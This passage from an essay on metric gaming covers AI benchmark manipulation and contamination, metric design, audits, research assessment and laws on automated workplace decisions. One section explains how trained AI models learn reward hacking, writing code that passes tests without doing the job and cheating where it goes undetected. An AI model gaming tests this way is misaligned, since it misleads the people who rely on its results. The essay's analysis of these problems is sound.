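Selective reporting is the simplest form of gaming. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each one's score by about 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. The paper also found that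 the site showed the big companies' closed models more often, which gave those companies more data on what visitors like.

The site's operators disputed some of the paper's figures and replied that any developer could test as many versions as it wanted. That reply addresses the charge of favouritism better than the charge that the chosen version's score was partly luck. Collecting fresh votes on that version would remove the luck, but a company could still tune its models to the tastes of the site's voters.

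A developer can also choose the conditions of a test. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that the model ran with special software that rival developers cannot use, and that it scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral software. Neither score is false, but only the lower one allows a fair comparison with other models. The higher one may matter more to someone who will use Astra with OpenAI's software.

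Contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data, can happen without bad intent because developers train models on much of the public web, which includes many benchmark questions and their answers. One way to detect it is to hide a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, cite research in which some commercial models filled in the missing option, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions. They also cite a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable.

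SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, had both contamination and faulty tests. A model solves a problem if its code passes the project's own tests. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. According to Landgrebe and Smith, OpenAI's staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4%, including tests that rejected correct code. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who solved everything correctly might score as low as 84%. The audit also found that models from several companies could reproduce some official solutions from memory. Tests that reject correct code lower a score and contamination raises it, so a result of 80% could be too low or too high.

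When SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark designed to limit contamination, first came out, leading models scored only about 23% on it. Similar models scored more than 70% on the older benchmark. Landgrebe and Smith, who believe that human-level AI is mathematically impossible, infer that the older scores largely reflected how companies had trained their models and the quirks of the tests. They acknowledge that the newer tasks are also longer and harder. It is impossible to tell from the two scores alone how much of the gap comes from this added difficulty.

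### How models differ from people who game

When an AI model is trained, selecting answers by a proxy for quality at first mostly finds better ones. As the pressure to score higher increases, it increasingly finds answers whose scores are too high because the proxy is flawed. This is somewhat like a hospital manager who earns points honestly while they are easy to earn and fakes the rest.

Human motives apply less easily to AI systems. Donald Roy's workmates held back output because they expected management to cut the piece rate, but the language model in the gold-model experiment had no wages to protect. Most Chicago teachers seem not to have altered their pupils' answer sheets, presumably because they thought cheating was wrong or feared for their jobs. A model has no career to lose and belongs to no profession. Developers can train it to behave as if it had scruples, and it may pick some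 up from human writing. But if they penalise only the cheating they detect, a model that cheats undetected does as well in training as an honest one.

An exploit learned by a model also spreads further and lasts longer than one found by a person. A teacher who finds a way to cheat uses it in her own classroom, whereas every copy of a model has the same learned behavior. The rewards usually stop after training, but the model may keep writing programs that pass tests without doing the job.

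### Scores that are hard to fake

Training on scores has nevertheless produced much of the recent progress in AI, and it works best where a system can raise its score only by doing the work. Mathematical proof comes closest to meeting this condition. Lean, a programming language for proofs, includes a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so a confident tone or extra length doesn't help. Google DeepMind trained its AlphaProof system on this kind of feedback, and the system solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. If the checker has no errors, searching longer produces more valid proofs, and the gold score does not peak and then fall.

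The checker can't confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly types "greater than 2 and less than 2". No number fits that description, so the statement is trivially true, and the checker will accept a proof of a few lines. For AlphaProof, people translated the Olympiad problems by hand. Mowshowitz mentions a claimed Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, which he had not yet covered. Anyone with the file can run the checker on such a proof, but it takes a mathematician to confirm that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis.

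Most work has no equivalent of Lean, which can check a long proof without human help. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) observe that the first widely used AI products made things people could check in seconds, such as images and short pieces of code. They expect the cost of automating work to fall faster than the cost of checking it, leading companies to increasingly use results nobody has verified. Their argument is theoretical, but it fits METR's difficulties, since a professional needs two working days just to establish that one task takes 16 hours.

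## Ways of limiting the damage, and what they cost

Checking results is expensive for hospitals and employers as well as for AI companies, so institutions often start by trying to design a metric that needs less checking. Manheim's *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023) describes the main ways of doing this and the drawbacks of each. It relies on argument and examples, so the evidence for most of its suggestions has to come from other sources.

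He advises designers to begin by "pre-gaming" a metric, which means imagining how staff could raise it without doing the work. This takes little effort, and it would probably have exposed the use of short-stay wards to meet the four-hour target. But a designer who then writes a rule against every trick can do harm. If a school counts a teacher's hours in class, she may neglect her lesson plans. If it also requires fixed hours of planning and meetings with colleagues, she can no longer decide which of these her pupils need most.

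### Several metrics

Adding measures is the usual answer to effort substitution. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, art and science don't affect it. Manheim thinks that even a crude measure, such as hours of art lessons, would discourage a head teacher from cutting art altogether. The experiments on surrogation also support using several measures. But extra measures don't help if the same trick works on all of them. A teacher who alters arithmetic answers can alter science answers too. Extra tests also take up more of the pupils' year.

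Somebody also has to decide whether to combine the measures. A single total needs weights, which brings back Bentham's problem of finding a common scale. Even a total of like things can mislead:

| | Share of pupils from poor families | Poor pupils who pass | Other pupils who pass | All pupils who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School A | 20% | 50% | 80% | 74% |
| School B | 70% | 55% | 85% | 64% |

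School B does better with both groups but scores ten points lower overall because it teaches more poor pupils. Manheim cites real education rankings that reverse in this way. Publishing the figures separately avoids the problem for parents, who can look up the column that matters to them. This is less useful to a minister awarding a single grant, who still has to weigh one column against another.

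### Secret, random and late choices

Keeping the details of a measure secret works when people understand the goal. A pupil who knows that an exam will cover chemistry, but not which questions will be on it, has to learn chemistry. People tend to work out a secret measure as they notice who gets rewarded, so Manheim suggests using it once and then replacing it, as exam boards do. Managers whose own results depend on the measure also have a reason to leak it. Secrecy makes it hard for workers to contest the measure.

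An employer can instead announce the possible measures and let chance decide which one counts. The school of the teacher who divides forty hours between arithmetic and experiments could test both, then toss a coin at the end of the year to decide which test sets her bonus. If she teaches only arithmetic, she gets a bonus for forty marks or for none. If she splits her time evenly, she gets a bonus for twenty marks either way. The average is the same, so a teacher who dislikes risk will split her time. In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) find that such schemes can produce more balanced effort, but expose staff to more risk.

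That risk is hard to defend to someone who taught well but lost the toss. The scheme also requires a test of experiments, and the lack of such a test was the original problem.

Evaluators can also choose the measure after the work is done, which lets them discard a figure that somebody has obviously gamed, such as ambulance response times with a spike at eight minutes. But a manager who has already seen the results can choose whichever measure favours his friends. Manheim would therefore publish a list of measures in advance and later let an outsider drop some or change their weights, but not add new ones. Staff would still have to wait until the end to learn how they had done.

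### Ceilings and review dates

Much gaming comes from pushing a number too far, so a designer can reward people for reaching a fixed level but not for exceeding it. When the Chinese company halved its quota of AI queries, the queries it lost were mostly worthless. But people may stop at the fixed level even when more would be useful, as some ambulance services did at 75%.

A limit meant as a safeguard can also become a target. Manheim gives the example of rules limiting airline crews' duty hours. Once airlines had to log the hours, they tried to schedule crews as close to the maximum as possible, and some crews may now work more than before.

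Manheim also recommends setting a date for reviewing each metric, because people's behaviour and the metric's uses change. A phonics test for British six-year-olds, for example, began as a way to find children who needed help with reading but soon became a way to judge their schools. Regular reviews might also have revealed the h-index's decline in physics some years earlier. But redefining a metric makes it harder to compare results across years. And if reviewers raise the required level whenever staff reach it, they give staff a reason to hold back, as Roy's workmates did.

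### Random audits

Falsified records call for a different remedy, which is to check some of them. Suppose a false entry gains an ambulance crew 10 and getting caught costs them 50. If auditors check a share p of all entries, chosen at random, and recognise every false one, a false entry is worth on average

10 − 50p

This falls to zero when p is 0.2, so checking more than one entry in five removes the gain. If auditors recognise only half of the false entries they check, they must check more than two in five.

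With a penalty of 500, checking just over one entry in fifty would be enough to deter cheating. Harsh penalties could therefore reduce the number of auditors needed, but they also make auditors' mistakes more harmful. If auditors check 2% of 100,000 honest entries and wrongly condemn one in a hundred of those checked, twenty honest crews face a penalty fifty times the gain from cheating.

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested audits in about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. He told some villages that government auditors would definitely check their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. Engineers then dug samples from the finished roads to estimate their real cost. Missing spending fell substantially, by eight percentage points, but a good deal of money still went missing. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the paid work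 to their relatives, which an audit of the accounts would not necessarily treat as an offence.

The accuracy of an audit depends partly on who employs the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms often reported readings just under the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report an experiment that assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

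This is strong evidence that independent audits can reduce lying. But they do nothing about effort substitution, such as the cancelled eye appointments.

### Lower stakes and more inspection

People have less reason to game a number when less depends on it, but they may also have less reason to improve. Wales stopped publishing tables of schools' exam results in 2001, while England continued. Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2013), in *A Natural Experiment in School Accountability*, estimated that the change lowered the average Welsh pupil's results by almost two grades in total across all the exams taken at 16. The English tables reported exam grades, so some of England's advantage may reflect coaching for exams. But it would take a lot of coaching to explain all of it, so the Welsh reform probably did some harm.

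Inspectors can look at what a metric doesn't measure. In *Subjective Performance Evaluation in the Public Sector* (2015), Hussain found that English inspectors' ratings helped to distinguish good schools from bad ones even after he took test scores into account. Pupils' test scores also rose after a school failed an inspection. But an inspector's grade is also a metric, and it can carry high stakes. In 2024 the British government abolished the one-word overall grade for English state schools, after a coroner found that an inspection contributed to a head teacher's suicide.

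### Research assessment

Universities are trying to replace some metrics with expert judgement. In 2012 a group of journal editors and publishers drafted the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which asks institutions not to judge researchers by the impact factors of the journals they publish in. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its recent articles receive. It is a poor guide to any one article because a few heavily cited articles can raise the average.

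Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), a mainly European group, sign a 2022 agreement on how to assess research. They commit to rely primarily on qualitative judgement by other researchers, with numbers in a supporting role, and to give up inappropriate uses of the impact factor and the h-index.

When Utrecht University announced in 2021 that it would stop using impact factors in hiring and promotion, more than 170 Dutch academics signed an open letter against the new approach. They feared that it would make decisions more arbitrary and lower the quality of research. A committee that reads and discusses an applicant's work can also find reasons to prefer someone it already knows. Applicants can in turn try to win the committee's favour, which Manheim calls "sucking up".

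Good evidence supports both fears. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. Each committee accepted less than a quarter of the papers, so each rejected more than half of those the other accepted. Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015), in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, studied a Spanish system that chose promotion committees by lottery. Candidates were about 50% more likely to succeed if the lottery picked their supervisor, a co-author or a colleague. Judging by the candidates' work over the next five years, bias explained this advantage better than the committee's inside knowledge did.

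A university can exclude evaluators who know a candidate, but this often removes the people who understand her work best. The risk of dropping a metric depends on which metric it is. The h-index has become a less reliable measure in physics, so a physics department gives up very little by ignoring it. In a field where citations still track quality, an applicant from an unknown university loses one of the few things she could point to when the committee prefers somebody's former student. It is safer for her if the committee still considers the numbers and has to explain any departure from them in writing.

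### Article 22

The law can give people rights against a score, which none of these methods does. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, lets people refuse decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the exemption rests on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

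The word "solely" weakens the rule, because a company can have an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Courts have partly closed this gap. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. In the same year a Dutch appeal court heard a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. A lower court had accepted that Uber's staff made the decisions, but the appeal court thought their role was little more than symbolic.

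These rulings show that judges will check whether the person who signed off on a decision really reviewed it. But the drivers had to bring a case and appeal it over several years, which few people who lose a gig job can do. Stewart sees Article 22 mainly as a remedy for opacity, and lists other ways a challenge can fail. A person may have evidence but nowhere to take it, appeal to someone who follows no clear standard, or win without anybody correcting the decision.

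### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has since written more specific rules for people who find work through apps. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that the Platform Work Directive bars platforms from letting an algorithm fire anyone and requires them to explain how their systems monitor and evaluate workers. Platforms may not track off-duty workers or predict who will join a union, and they must consult workers' representatives before making major changes to these systems. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports that workers can also contest significant decisions and ask for human review of them.

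The directive also presumes that someone is an employee if the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that national law and practice largely determine which facts count as direction and control.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put all this into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to a count by the news site EUobserver, cited in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had adopted parts of it, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. Human Rights Watch says Germany had not published a draft by late November.

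A country can meet the directive's deadline without changing much. Estonia chose a minimal version, and Delovye Vedomosti's *Платформы довольны* (2026) quotes a manager at Bolt, the Estonian ride-hailing company, who was pleased that its drivers would remain independent contractors. The draft did require a person to take part in any decision to dismiss a worker, block an account or limit pay. The newspaper says that the final directive dropped the presumption of employment, but Human Rights Watch and Legal 500 describe the presumption as part of the law. A researcher quoted in Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) fears that Czechia could use the directive as cover for weakening protections in other industries.

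The European Commission can take countries to court for implementing EU law late, but the process is slow. Human Rights Watch notes that the court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay over a whistle-blower directive, more than three years after the deadline.

### Quotas and dismissals in California

California has tried to regulate the quota itself. Since 2022, large warehouse employers have had to tell each worker in writing how many tasks she must perform and what will happen if she falls short. KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* reports that the required speed also must not be dangerous or prevent workers from taking breaks or using the toilet.

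In May 2024 California's Labor Commissioner cited Amazon for 59,017 violations at two warehouses. The fines were $100 per violation, according to 404 Media, and totaled $5.9 million, or about $2,000 for each of the nearly 3,000 workers affected. Amazon argued that it had no quotas to disclose because it compared workers with their peers. The commissioner replied that any speed workers must keep up to avoid discipline is a quota. Amazon appealed, according to Fortune (2024).

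The commissioner's interpretation matters because workers who are ranked against one another can't know during a shift how fast they have to work. An employer that has to put the required pace in writing must settle on a number, which workers can then challenge or agree among themselves not to exceed. But these citations were for failing to give written notice, so they don't show whether the law has slowed a dangerous pace of work.

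Enforcement also looks limited. CalMatters' *California hits Amazon with fines under warehouse worker law* (2024) reports more than 1,100 workplaces under the law and nearly 100 site visits between 2022 and June 2024. However, the state told ABC7 that it had made 650 "compliance visits" and found overwhelming compliance. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a visit.

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect in July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as witness interviews. If that person can't corroborate the result, or finds it misleading, the employer may not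 use it. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied on such a system and, if she asks, describe the data about her.

The Act does not define "primarily", so employers have a reason to claim that the software was only one factor among several. The Act is also narrower than a bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. Newsom complained that the earlier bill required notices from firms "using even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), lawmakers removed workers' right to sue from the new bill before it passed, leaving enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

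The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes $50 of a manager's time, an employer saves money by skipping it unless the chance of a penalty is above one in ten. National Law Review's *Four New California Laws Reshape the Rules for Workplace AI* mentions possible punitive damages and legal fees, which would lower that threshold. Judging by the record of the warehouse law, the actual chance of a penalty seems to be below one in ten.

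### Whether reviewers correct anything

Article 22, the directive and the new Californian law all rely on a human reviewer to notice when the software is wrong, but reviewers often barely intervene. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups that qualified for different help. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. They may have been rubber-stamping the results, or the program may have been nearly always right. Such accuracy seems unlikely, since the program used only a short questionnaire and some basic personal details.

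Reviewers who do intervene often make decisions worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American bail judges who could overrule a risk score. When they did, 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it, apparently because they used relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to dramatic details. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) similarly found that managers who more often overruled a job test hired staff who left sooner.

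The most encouraging evidence for human review comes from a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania that used software to score the risk in each call. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. They could compare the score with the caller's account and other records, which a reviewer who sees only the score cannot do.

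Overall accuracy may also be the wrong test of a review. Suppose software recommends 1,000 dismissals, of which 100 are mistakes. A reviewer reverses 60 of the mistakes, but also reverses 90 dismissals that were justified. The number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 130, but 60 people keep jobs they would have wrongly lost. Ignoring the reviewer's time, the review is worth having if wrongly losing a job is more than one and a half times as bad as wrongly keeping one.

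An employer could test its reviewers by mixing a few cases with known errors into their work, much as airports test security staff by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of bags. If the reviewers approve those cases too, the review isn't working as a check. Regulators could ask for the results, although the share of planted errors that reviewers catch would then become a target as well.
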